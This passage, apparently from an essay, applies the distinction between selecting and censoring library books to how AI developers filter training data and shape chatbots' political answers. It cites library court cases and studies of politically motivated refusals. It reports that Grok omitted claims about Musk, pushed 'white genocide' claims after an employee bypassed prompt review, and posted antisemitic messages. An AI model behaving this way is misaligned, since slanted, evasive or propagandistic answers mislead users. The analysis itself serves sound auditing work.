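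Running a second filter over the flagged documents could help. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, the two together would remove 90,250 fabrications and only 3,960 sound documents. But filters that respond to the same words tend to make the same mistakes. One person would need about five working years to read all 293,000 flagged documents at two minutes each. Reading a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate what share is sound to within about five percentage points.

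The developers of a Swedish news model checked their filters in a similar way. According to *Reading the News* (2026), they examined the flagged articles and repeatedly adjusted the filters to balance removing good articles against keeping bad ones. Most of what they excluded was probably uncontroversial, since the largest category was automatically generated articles, typically on sports results, property sales and the weather.

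A developer can also base a filter on more than isolated words. To measure political content rather than remove it, Ceron and colleagues used language models to label documents as left, neutral or right. They told the models to consider word choice, political positions and the issues covered. A developer that flagged articles by partisan vocabulary alone might remove a report that quotes a party's slogan only to dispute it.

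Suppose the news group in the hypothetical case published 6,000 articles on the election and fabricated 300 of them. The filter described above would flag 285 of the fabrications and 114 sound articles. The developer used no filter to find the fabrications and instead applied the lower weight to all 6,000 articles, including the 5,700 sound ones.

### Judging the content, not its author

Asheim accused censors of asking about an author's nationality, politics or religion instead of the book's contents. The same California committee condemned the textbook *Land of the Soviets* as communist propaganda after finding its editor's name on a list alongside well-known communists.

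A developer that treats all of one publisher's articles alike risks the same mistake, though a publisher's record can be relevant. If a newspaper has invented sources before, a reader has good reason to doubt its next exclusive. Its support for a political party is a much weaker reason for doubt. Asheim did not discuss track records, but it seems reasonable to extend his view to say that a fact about a publisher should count only as far as it predicts whether the content is true, and that checking the content itself is better where possible.

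The hypothetical developer should therefore be able to show how it checked the group's election articles and how often they were false. It should also explain why the lower weight applies only to articles about the election. That narrow rule makes sense if all the fabrications were about the election, but if the group also fabricated stories about crime and hospitals, a concern about fabrication would justify checking those as well.

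In post-training, the equivalent mistake is to tell raters to mark down any answer that cites the news group. Raters told to mark down any answer that repeats a false claim, whatever the claim's source, would be judging the content.

### Trusting the user

According to Asheim, the selector considers how a rational, intelligent adult would respond to a book, while the censor worries about "the weak, the warped, and the irrational." This distinction applies less well to chatbots than to libraries. A reader can see who wrote and published a book and judge it accordingly, but a chatbot user often gets a single answer drawn from many sources, with no sign that a particular figure came from an unreliable newspaper. A developer can therefore trust its users completely and still want to keep invented vote counts out of the training text.

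Post-training is closer to Asheim's case because the developer decides what the model tells users about a claim it has already learned. The developer could train the model to describe the losing party's allegations, identify who made them and explain how the courts ruled. If the developer instead trains it not to mention the allegations because people might believe them, the developer is protecting users from an idea.

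The wording of the developer's reason matters for testing it. Someone can check a claim about the articles, such as "The group invented several vote counts." But "These articles could weaken trust in the election" is a prediction about readers, and it would apply equally to an accurate report of fraud.

### Reversing the parties

Asheim warned that people mistake agreement for quality, but none of his four contrasts directly checks for this. A developer can check with a reversal test, in which it swaps the two parties, keeps everything else the same and considers whether it would still make the change.

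To test its reason for an exclusion, the developer should first write the rule without naming anyone. The rule might halve the weight of election articles from any outlet that fabricated at least five in a random sample of 100. The developer then applies the rule to every outlet in the training text, and people who don't know which outlet they are reading decide the doubtful cases. The developer fails the test if it halves the weight of an outlet on one political side but gives full weight to an outlet on the other side that fabricated seven of its 100 articles.

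A rule can pass the test even if it excludes more of one side's outlets, since those outlets may have fabricated more stories. Neutral wording doesn't guarantee a pass. A rule against outlets that "disputed the certified result" names no party, but it would probably affect mainly those that supported the loser. The developer could check whether it would still accept the rule's exclusions for an earlier election that the other party lost.

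An auditor can apply a similar idea to a finished model by asking it matched questions. In *Relative Bias* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 stood out from several comparison models in all ten categories of a 100-question set about sensitive topics in China, but did not differ significantly from them on 100 questions about the United States. The results can't show why DeepSeek's developers treated the two countries differently, or whether they meant to.

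### Separating politics from safety

Developers often say that a model refuses a political request for safety reasons. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* by trying to remove the political intent from a request and checking whether the model still refused.

Researchers assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that governments or the platform had suppressed in five countries, and half from a collection of prompts about China, which they also adapted to other countries. They sent each prompt to seven models. Then they had GPT-4o extract the topics from each prompt and insert them into a simple question beginning "Can you answer questions about". They reasoned that a model has no safety reason to refuse such a harmless question, so they counted a refusal as censorship.

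| Model | Refused the original prompt | Refused the stripped question | Gave an unusable answer to the stripped question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 25.8% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 0% |

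The refusal rates leave out unusable answers, such as irrelevant text or a repetition of the question. To compare the two rates, Yadav and colleagues calculated the share of refusals that disappeared:

susceptibility = 1 − (refusal rate for stripped questions ÷ refusal rate for original prompts)

For Llama 3.3 70B this was 97%, which suggests that the model had refused the prompts because of what they asked for, not because of their topics. For the DeepSeek model it was only 54%. The paper concludes that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B actively censor. The evidence against Llama 3.1 8B is weak, because 87% of its answers to the stripped questions were unusable and its 26.7% refusal rate covers only the other 13%. The DeepSeek figure is more reliable, although it comes from a smaller model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

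The design also has a problem, because the stripped question still names the political topic and drops the request to do something with it. Discussing a protest is a different task from writing a call to join one. A fall in refusals could therefore mean that the model had objected to a harmful request or to a political one. The paper is inconsistent about this, first treating a fall in refusals as a sign of political censorship and later treating the remaining refusals as the sign.

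Some of the original prompts were probably harmful anyway. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined what was apparently an earlier version of the same China collection and found that o3-mini-high, an American model, also refused about 83% of the prompts. Many were unsafe requests with a Chinese setting. Naseh and colleagues therefore built a new set of about 10,030 prompts that three models from American companies did not flag as unsafe but that DeepSeek-R1 would not answer normally. DeepSeek-R1 responded to 97.3% of these with a standard pro-government statement and openly refused the other 2.7%.

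In their other experiment, Yadav and colleagues separated politics from harm more directly. They estimated which part of a model's internal representation distinguished political prompts from harmful but non-political ones, and removed it. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 14.9%, and OLMo 7B's fell from 21.0% to 9.4%. This suggests that Llama 3.1 8B had refused largely because the prompts were political. However, the same procedure made a separate safety-checking model stop working altogether, so it can damage more than a model's representation of politics.

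A developer could run a simpler check with four kinds of request: harmful and political, harmful and non-political, harmless and political, and harmless and non-political. A model with a safety rule should refuse both harmful kinds at about the same rate and answer both harmless kinds. If it answers a harmless question about a disputed football match but refuses one about the disputed election, safety is a poor explanation for the refusal.

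### When the change adds knowledge

In 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on topics the original avoided. In the model's public description, *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it aimed to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship and promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information."

According to eWeek, experts chose about 300 sensitive topics for the retraining. When asked how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, the original model avoided the question and supported China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 analysed the risks, including Chinese export bans and cyberattacks. Perplexity reported that the new model did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also describes retrained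 versions that refused fewer political questions and kept their reasoning ability.

By Asheim's standards, this was a good start. He thought a selector should increase the number of viewpoints readers can find, and people could learn more from R1 1776 than from the original. But Perplexity's evidence did not fully support its promise. The company used more than 1,000 questions to measure how often the model evaded a subject or gave an overly sanitised answer, and did not measure how accurate or balanced the answers were.

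Even evasion was hard to rule out with a fixed set of questions. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for refused topics without a prepared list. A smaller version of R1 1776 did well, but a compressed copy of it, which takes less memory to run, still gave refusals that followed the party line.

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) shows why a model that doesn't refuse questions can still be biased. Ko tested models whose internal feature for producing refusals had been removed. On a scale from −1 (the Chinese government's position on Taiwan) to +1 (Taiwan's own), one original model scored +0.58 in Traditional Chinese characters and +0.05 in Simplified ones. Removing its refusals changed its scores by at most 0.06. Perplexity used a different method, so R1 1776 may not have the same problem, but counting refusals could not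 show whether it does.

Adding knowledge to a model by retraining it also replaces the answer it used to give, whereas adding a book to a library leaves the others on the shelf. Whoever writes the new answers decides which sources to trust and what to leave out. Perplexity also chose its topics selectively, because it set out to correct one government's censorship. Applying the reversal test would mean asking whether Perplexity would also retrain a model that avoided subjects embarrassing to the United States.

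Adding and removing training data can even have the same effect on a source's share of the data. Suppose the news group supplies 10% of the election coverage in the hypothetical case. Halving its weight would reduce its share to 5 ÷ (5 + 90), or 5.3%. Keeping its weight and doubling everyone else's would give 10 ÷ (10 + 180), which is also 5.3%. If the developer has room for the extra text, the second method is better for the model's knowledge, because the model trains on the group's articles as often as before and can still learn facts that only the group reported.

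Additions therefore need the same scrutiny as exclusions, both of their content and of who chose it. They probably need less initial justification, because a user can check a new statement against other sources but may never notice that a fact is missing. The hypothetical developer should consider adding court rulings and official results before it reduces the weight of any source.

### Librarians who avoided trouble

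Asheim's tests depend on people applying them honestly, and a study published six years after his essay suggested that many Californian librarians did not follow their own principles. Marjorie Fiske's *Book Selection and Censorship* (1959) drew on 204 interviews with librarians and school administrators in 26 communities. Nearly half of those interviewed firmly supported the freedom to read. Yet nearly two-thirds of the librarians said they had decided against a book because someone might find it or its author controversial, and nearly one-fifth habitually avoided all such material.

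Mediavilla adds that more than 80% of the libraries restricted the circulation of some items and almost a third of the jurisdictions had permanently removed controversial ones. Fiske found little evidence of outside complaints about the books. Librarians seem to have feared complaints that hadn't happened, in a state where legislators had been investigating authors and textbooks for years. One librarian had avoided books about communism partly because "I might seem dangerous to some people."

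Asheim had already called this kind of avoidance censorship. He wrote that a librarian who rejects a book for fear of trouble has judged it by his own "devotion to three square meals a day." Many of the librarians Fiske studied would count as censors by Asheim's definition, although they weren't hostile to the ideas in the books. A developer that makes its model vague about an election to avoid angry headlines is in a similar position.

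The famous percentages from Fiske's study should be treated with some caution. In *Heat, Humility, and Hubris*, Latham (2014) notes that the interviewers made no recordings and sometimes reconstructed conversations from memory. The original data have never turned up, so nobody can recalculate the figures. Latham also argues that some of the librarians may have been exercising professional judgment about what suited their communities. An early reviewer similarly complained that the study treated librarians as restrictive if they did not buy the racy bestseller *Peyton Place*, even though the novel had little literary quality. The "two-thirds" also counts librarians who had rejected a controversial book at any time, so it doesn't mean that they rejected two-thirds of such books. The study is good evidence that people can believe in selection and practise something else, but weaker evidence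 of how often they do.

### Political balance on the shelves

More recent studies have looked at what libraries hold. Brookings' *Politics and school libraries* describes a search of the catalogues of 6,631 American school libraries in the spring of 2022. Compared with libraries in liberal areas, those in conservative areas held fewer books on race, abortion and LGBTQ+ subjects, and more Christian fiction. High schools in communities one standard deviation more conservative were 20% less likely to hold a given title on race and 13% less likely to hold an LGBTQ+ one, after adjusting for collection size, the rate of new purchases and student enrolment.

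Even in the most conservative areas, at least 94% of high schools had at least one title from each of the three controversial lists, so the gap was far from a ban. The study also can't show whether librarians chose books they agreed with, books their communities wanted or books that would cause no trouble, since each motive would produce the same pattern.

Part of the study gives some evidence that fear affected which books schools held. The following autumn, high schools in districts that had faced book challenges were 0.55 percentage points less likely to hold a given recent LGBTQ+ title, after allowing for how many older LGBTQ+ titles they held. That difference is equal to 55% of the average. However, only 82 of the schools were in such districts, and those districts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

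Similarly, Ithaka S+R's *Censorship and Academic Freedom in the Public University Library* (2024) found no direct censorship of collections, but found that state and university politics influenced what libraries added. The report is based on interviews with 15 library leaders, ten of them in states with restrictive policies on diversity programmes, according to Higher Ed Today's *How Public University Libraries Are Defending Academic Freedom*.

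Some librarians argue that the main bias runs the other way. *Conservatives Censor Where It Counts*, a post on a blog by librarians critical of their profession, compared library holdings of often-challenged books with those of conservative books. Libraries held the challenged books many times more often, in some cases by a factor of around 100. This is weak evidence of political preference, because the result depends heavily on which titles are compared. Many libraries also tend to have already bought the books that attract many challenges.

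Even a sound count would not prove bias. The American Library Association's *Politics in American Libraries* asks for a variety of perspectives on each issue, not an equal number of items for every viewpoint. A library might reasonably own ten books on one side of a debate and six on the other if publishers produced more good books on the first side, but owning ten and none would be harder to defend. For a training text, counting the documents on each side can show where to look for a problem, but someone still has to examine how the difference arose.

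### How far Asheim's reply succeeds

Asheim expected critics to say that motives are hidden and that a censor will always claim good ones. He replied that good motives are possible even if some people claim them falsely, and that we have to check what people say against what they do. That is enough to show that selection and censorship differ, but not to show an outsider which one has happened. For that, Asheim relied mainly on the integrity of librarians, who had to earn the public's confidence. Fiske's findings suggest that integrity was not enough, at least when librarians were afraid.

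A company's motives are harder to establish than one librarian's. An engineer may support a change in order to remove fabrications, while an executive supports the same change to please a politician. Courts have methods of inferring a hidden motive from how an organisation reached its decision that go beyond anything in Asheim's essay.

He largely conceded that the standards are subjective, and argued instead about how people apply them. But his four contrasts also leave room for judgment. Two honest people may disagree about whether an article's value outweighs its errors, or whether one false paragraph spoils the whole article. A developer can at least measure how much people disagree by having several of them rate the same articles separately.

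Asheim's essay is least useful against selectors who favour views they share. He saw the danger clearly, but a biased selector can look for merit, read the whole book, ignore the author and trust the reader, and still find more merit on one side. Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, the hypothetical developer can test for this bias. It could remove the publishers' names from 200 election articles, half from the news group and half from outlets on the other side, and ask reviewers with different political views to mark the fabrications. If the reviewers agree on most of them and far more are in the news group's articles, the developer has a reason for the exclusion that people on both sides can accept. If each reviewer finds fabrications mainly in articles from the side they oppose, the developer doesn't yet have a reliable way to tell which articles are false.

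## Spotting pretext in how a decision was made

Suppose the reviewers agree that most of the fabrications are in the news group's articles. The developer then has a good reason for the lower weight, but it may have acted for a different reason. Perhaps an executive who disliked the group's politics asked for the change, and someone looked for fabricated stories afterwards. Lawyers use the word "pretext" for an acceptable stated reason that hides the real one.

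Outsiders can't observe a motive, but they can often find out how a decision came about. A developer with a sound reason usually loses little by following its normal procedure, since the reason should survive review. If the real reason would embarrass the developer, avoiding review has an obvious advantage. Departures from procedure should therefore be more common among pretextual decisions than among honest ones. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a departure should count:

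odds of pretext after the departure = odds before × (chance of a departure if pretextual ÷ chance of a departure if honest)

Suppose, using invented percentages, that an auditor believes one in five changes of this kind is pretextual, which makes the odds of pretext 1 to 4. If 60% of pretextual changes skip review and only 15% of honest ones do, a skipped review is four times as likely when the change is pretextual, so it raises the odds to 4 to 4, an even chance. But if staff skip review for 60% of honest and pretextual changes alike, a skipped review leaves the odds at 1 to 4. An auditor therefore has to learn what the company normally does before treating anything as a departure, and one departure will rarely settle whether a change was pretextual.

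### A school board that ignored its own policy

American courts have weighed this kind of evidence in disputes over library books. The best-known case began in September 1975, when three members of the school board in Island Trees, New York, attended a conference of a conservative parents' organisation and came back with lists of objectionable books. The district's schools had eleven of them. According to the Supreme Court's *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), the board then gave an "unofficial direction" to take the books off the shelves. The superintendent objected that the district's existing policy for such complaints called for him to appoint a committee to study the books, but the board repeated its order.

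When the order became public, the board issued a press release that called the books "anti-American" and "just plain filthy". It appointed a review committee of four parents and four school staff only after issuing the release. The committee recommended keeping five books, removing two and lending one only with parental approval, and made no recommendation on the other three. The board put one book back without restriction and another with parental approval, removed the remaining nine, and gave no reasons for overruling the committee.

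Five students sued. A trial judge ruled for the board without a trial, an appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a trial was necessary. Justice William Brennan wrote that school boards may not remove library books simply because they dislike the ideas in them. He gave the example of a Democratic board that removes every book written by or in favour of Republicans. The improper motive had to be decisive, meaning the board would have kept the books without it.

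Brennan's test helps when an engineer has a sound reason for a change and an executive has a hidden one. The auditor can ask whether the developer would have made the change if the executive had not wanted it. If the engineer proposed the change before the executive got involved, that would be good evidence that the developer would have made it anyway.

The board in *Pico* had complained of obscenity and brutality, but one of the books it removed, *A Reader for Writers*, contained no such language. Asked for an example of anti-Americanism, two board members both pointed to a novel that mentions that George Washington owned slaves. Brennan thought this evidence would not have been decisive alone. He wrote that the case would have been "very different" if the board had used "established, regular, and facially unbiased procedures". The evidence suggested that the board might have done the opposite,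 but the Court left its actual motive to be determined at trial.

Courts could treat two similar removals differently because of how each decision was made. In the Second Circuit's *Pico v. Board of Education*, Judge Jon Newman explained that his court had previously let school boards remove vulgar books for being vulgar, but that *Pico* needed a trial because the students had factual support for their claims about the board's motive and the circumstances of the removal. But judges can read the same circumstances differently. One of Newman's colleagues saw "an unusual and irregular intervention" by people not normally involved in running the libraries, while another thought the board had acted "carefully, conscientiously and responsibly".

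Brennan's opinion was a plurality opinion, meaning it had more support than any other on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. Two justices joined all of it. Harry Blackmun joined most of it, including the test of motive, but did not accept that students have a right to receive information from a school library. Byron White cast the fifth vote but wanted a trial first and saw no need to say yet what the First Amendment required. Five justices therefore agreed on the result, but no constitutional rule had a majority. Less than two months later, the board voted to return the books.

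Blackmun also adopted Newman's distinction between removing a book and never buying it. Libraries have many reasons not to buy a book, most obviously money, but few good reasons to remove one they already own when the shelves are not full. The hypothetical developer already has the news group's articles and has room for them, so its decision resembles a removal. A developer that declined to pay for a licence to the same articles could more easily explain its decision.

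### The weeding defence in Llano County

The Island Trees board openly disliked the books it removed. Officials in Llano County, Texas, gave a more neutral explanation for removing 17 books from a public library. The Fifth Circuit's *Little v. Llano County* (2025) records that the library's director, Amber Milum, said she had ultimately removed them under a standard weeding method called CREW. Seven of the books were humorous children's books such as *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. The others included Maurice Sendak's picture book *In the Night Kitchen*, a sex-education book, novels about gay and transgender teenagers, and two books about the history of racism.

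CREW stands for Continuous Review, Evaluation, and Weeding. The method comes from a Texas state library manual, *CREW*, which Larson (2012) revised. SELCO, a library cooperative, says it combines a book's age, the time since it was last borrowed, and the six MUSTIE factors, such as whether the book is misleading or worn. For example, a library might examine science books that are more than ten years old or that nobody has borrowed for three years, then check them against the MUSTIE factors. Texas stopped updating the manual in 2025, but the South Dakota State Library's *Public Librarian's Guide to Weeding* still recommends the basic approach.

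The evidence about how the Llano library chose the books did not fit routine weeding. In November 2021, a resident emailed the county's senior official a list of library books that also appeared on a state legislator's list of books about sex and race. She called what she had found "pornographic filth". Milum told staff to pull every book on the resident's list, and they reviewed no others then. Within a week Milum had removed eight of the 17 books, none of which she had read.

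Milum testified that *In the Night Kitchen* was worn and that few people borrowed it, but she acknowledged that people had borrowed it regularly and that the library had no record of any damage. The head librarian, Martina Castelan, testified that 11 of the 17 removals broke the county's own weeding rules, and the county's lawyers chose not to cross-examine her. She accepted that one novel, *Freakboy*, met the criteria because it had been borrowed only once, in 2016, but the library normally weeded in August. The county later appointed several of the people who had asked for the removals to a new library advisory board, which closed its meetings to the public.

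The trial judge found that the weeding explanation was probably a pretext and ordered the library to put the books back.

### How a neutral checklist can hide a choice

A book can meet the MUSTIE criteria and still leave the shelf for another reason. Suppose a library has 10,000 books, each of the six factors applies to 10% of them, and the factors are unrelated to one another. The share of books that meet at least one factor is:

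1 − 0.9⁶ = 46.9%

Nearly half the collection, about 4,690 books, would then qualify for removal. The actual share would be lower, because old books also tend to be worn and little used, so the factors overlap. But a checklist that requires only one factor will still cover many books that the library doesn't intend to remove.

Suppose a resident complains about 50 books. By chance alone, about 23 of them would meet at least one factor on the checklist. If the library removes those 23, it can truthfully say that every removed book met its criteria, but about 4,660 other books that also met them are still on the shelves. The library removed those 23 rather than the others because the resident complained about them, and it used the checklist to justify the removals.

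An auditor can detect this by applying the checklist to a random sample of the whole collection, not just the removed books, and counting how many books the library kept even though they qualified for removal. Castelan's testimony about *Freakboy* shows why the comparison matters. The book qualified under the rules, but that didn't explain why the library examined it in November as part of a list of complaints.

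Applying some of the criteria also involves political judgment. The Fifth Circuit quoted the CREW manual's advice to weed "biased, racist, or sexist terminology or views" and books with outdated political ideas. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan, who wrote the court's main opinion, called this advice viewpoint discrimination, meaning it treats books differently because of the positions they take. He had a point, since two librarians could disagree about which views are biased or outdated. Flexible criteria are easier to fit to a book that someone already wants to remove, so it is more important to check that staff apply them to the whole collection.

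Developers' filters raise the same problem. A quality checklist might let the developer reduce the weight of articles that are duplicated, outdated, badly written, poorly sourced or inflammatory. Many election articles from any partisan outlet would meet at least one of these conditions. The developer should therefore report how many articles from other outlets met the same conditions but kept their full weight.

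### When a court declines to ask about motive

The county appealed, and on May 23, 2025, the Fifth Circuit, with all its eligible judges sitting (en banc), dismissed the residents' free speech claims by ten votes to seven. Duncan wrote that both sides of the court agreed that county officials had ordered the books removed in response to public complaints. The majority did not conclude that weeding was the real reason, but held that the officials' motive made no legal difference, because the First Amendment right to receive information does not let library users challenge a removal.

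One of their arguments is a serious objection to any test of motive. A library may want to remove a book by a former Ku Klux Klan leader. Under most versions of the test, the removal is lawful if the library calls the book inaccurate but not if it dislikes the book's viewpoint. Duncan argued that these are often the same judgment in different words. When a three-judge panel of the same court heard the case earlier, the two judges who sided with the residents disagreed about nine of the 17 books.

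Judge Stephen Higginson replied for the seven dissenters that courts often have to determine people's motives, and that a hard question is no reason to abandon a constitutional protection. He also listed the evidence of political motive and noted that the majority had found no clear error in the trial judge's findings. Evidence about procedure partly answers Duncan's objection, because an auditor doesn't have to decide whether a book deserved its place to establish who proposed removing it, when, and whether anyone had read it.

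Seven of the ten judges in the majority also argued that a public library's choice of books is the government's own speech, which the First Amendment does not restrict. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, pointed out that this part of the opinion is not binding precedent, because only seven of the court's 17 judges joined it.

The case for this view is that choosing other people's work can express something, as when newspapers choose which opinion pieces to print or museums choose which paintings to show. The Supreme Court has held that a city speaks for itself when it accepts some donated monuments for a park and refuses others. Duncan argued that a library likewise tells the public, "These books are worth reading." Public libraries have made such judgments since the nineteenth century, when many excluded most novels as bad for readers' morals. Residents who dislike the selection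 can vote for different officials and can still buy the excluded books.

Opponents doubt that readers see a library this way. In 2024, the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected the same argument about school libraries, partly because a government that spoke through such varied books would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". Duncan answered that the message is in the selection, not the words of each book. The doctrine could also protect almost any exclusion. At the hearing, the county's lawyer accepted that a public library could remove every book about hunting without violating the free speech clause, though he hoped political constraints would deter such a removal. Higginson added that many people can't afford to buy the books their library removes.

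Duncan seems right that selecting books can be expressive. But the county said it removed these books for wear or low use, and a library that discards a book for those reasons isn't expressing a view of its ideas. If the removals did express the county's opinion of the books, the county gave the wrong reason for at least some of them.

On December 8, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the residents' appeal. Publishers Weekly's *Supreme Court Denies Petition to Hear Little v. Llano County* (2025) quotes one resident saying that the Court gave no explanation. Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, but the ruling still applies in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

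The First Amendment does not restrain a private developer, so the developer does not need the government-speech argument. But its stated reasons for changing a model may still be false. Users deciding whether to trust the model have reason to ask why the developer changed it, even where no court would ask.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, a chatbot that also answers questions on his social network, X. In 2025, changes to Grok's system prompt repeatedly affected what it said about politics. The company's explanations of those changes can be examined in the same way.

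In February, Grok briefly left out unflattering claims about Musk and Donald Trump. According to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, it was following an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed an employee who had acted without permission and said the company had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

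At about 3:15 am Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users asked about something else. xAI said the change instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and broke the company's internal policies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI also said that whoever made the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* noted.

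xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and a log of changes, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not say who had made the change. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI also failed to explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first. The prompts xAI published were essentially technical instructions.

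The timing, the single topic and the bypassed review all fit xAI's account of an employee acting alone. They would also fit an instruction that someone senior informally requested and the company later disowned. Access logs, the employee's messages and a record of any disciplinary action could distinguish the two, but xAI published none of these. By May, xAI had known from the earlier incident for about three months that one person could change Grok's political instructions, so the second bypass suggests weak controls, whoever was responsible.

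xAI itself made the next change over the July 4 weekend, when it told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, provided there was good evidence for them, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, and xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day.

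xAI later apologised and blamed a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes it as saying that an update had introduced "deprecated code", meaning old code no longer intended for use, which made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X. Among the instructions that xAI blamed, Dataconomy lists one to "reflect the tone and context of the post". A copy of the company's statement, *Groks instructies*, puts the time the update was active at 16 hours and describes the tests that xAI normally runs before a release. An auditor would want to know whether this update went through those tests and, if so, why they missed the problem.

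Accidental reuse of old code is a plausible cause of the worst posts, since xAI had little to gain from them. The instructions about political incorrectness and media bias need a separate explanation, because xAI had added them only days earlier.

Musk's public complaints about Grok suggest a pretext. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to "low fertility rates", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The new answer matched a view Musk holds. An owner may reasonably object to a chatbot that states a contestable opinion as fact, but that objection applies to the new answer too.

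The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper tried to measure the overall effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its system prompt. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that, by July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on the government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

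These figures measure the effect of the changes, not the intention behind them. The leftward shifts could mean that xAI was not aiming for a consistent political direction, or that it was but had imperfect control over the model. xAI says it wants Grok to be politically neutral and to seek the truth. If that was why it made the changes, internal records should show staff testing answers for accuracy and correcting errors that favoured either side. Records consisting mainly of answers Musk disliked would point to pretext.

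In another incident that year, X users found that the newly released Grok 4 searched for Musk's own posts when answering political questions. AI News' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reported that xAI then appeared to remove the behaviour by changing its published prompt, without announcing the change. Outsiders could see the new text because xAI had published it, but a prompt doesn't record who asked for a change or why.

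### Warning signs and innocent explanations

An auditor who suspects pretext can look for a few signs, each of which could also have an honest explanation.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The developer wrote the rule after making the decision | The case exposed a gap in the existing rules | Whether the developer then applied the rule to every other source |
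| The change affects only one target | Only one outlet has the problem | Results of the same check on similar outlets |
| The change skipped normal review | Staff faced an emergency, or often skip review | How other changes went through that month, and whether anyone reviewed this one later |
| The developer acted in haste | The model was spreading a harmful error | Whether waiting would have caused harm, and whether the quick fix was temporary |
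| No record of the decision exists | The company keeps poor records of everything | Records of non-political changes by the same team |
| The stated reason changes or doesn't fit the material | The developer spoke before it had finished investigating | Whether new evidence came with the new explanation |

Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but an auditor shouldn't treat them as independent. A rushed change is likely to skip review and leave no record, so one genuine emergency could produce all three signs. A tidy procedure doesn't rule out pretext either, because people with a hidden motive can also hold reviews and keep records.

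In the hypothetical case, it would be especially useful to know whether the developer first checked election articles for fabrications before or after someone first proposed reducing the news group's weight. If the check came first and covered many outlets, the stated reason probably led to the decision. If the proposal came first and the developer then checked only the news group, the fabrications may be real, but the developer found them while looking for a justification.

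## Checking for government pressure

If a government official first proposed the lower weight, an auditor has to examine the official's reasons as well as the developer's. A real problem with fabricated stories may no longer be enough to justify the change.

Officials can fine a developer, open an investigation, block its service or cancel its contracts, so a developer may agree to a request from them that it would refuse from anyone else. They also have a personal interest in what a model knows about politics, because much of that knowledge concerns their own conduct. And they can approach every developer at once. A user who dislikes one company's choices can normally try another chatbot, but that won't help if the same ministry has influenced both companies.

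According to Calvet-Bademunt (2026), in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide, so a government may influence the answers models give to people it doesn't govern. He and his colleagues at a Vanderbilt University think tank studied 12 countries and regions. They found that governments often control what models say through existing rules, such as national security or anti-state propaganda laws. An auditor who looked only for laws about AI would miss these rules.

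### Requests that carry a threat

Officials can suppress material without ordering anyone to remove it. In the 1950s, Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for people under 18. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but its notices reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity, and a police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what they had done about the list. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, because people rarely ignore a veiled threat of prosecution. An auditor should therefore ask what an official could do to a developer that refused a request, even a polite one.

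Proving that a request changed anything is harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. The Supreme Court dismissed the case 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. It found that the plaintiffs had not tied the removals closely enough to the officials, since the platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had sometimes acted before the officials contacted them. A developer's internal records could settle such a question much more easily, because they show what staff were planning before an official contacted them.

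### Five kinds of intervention

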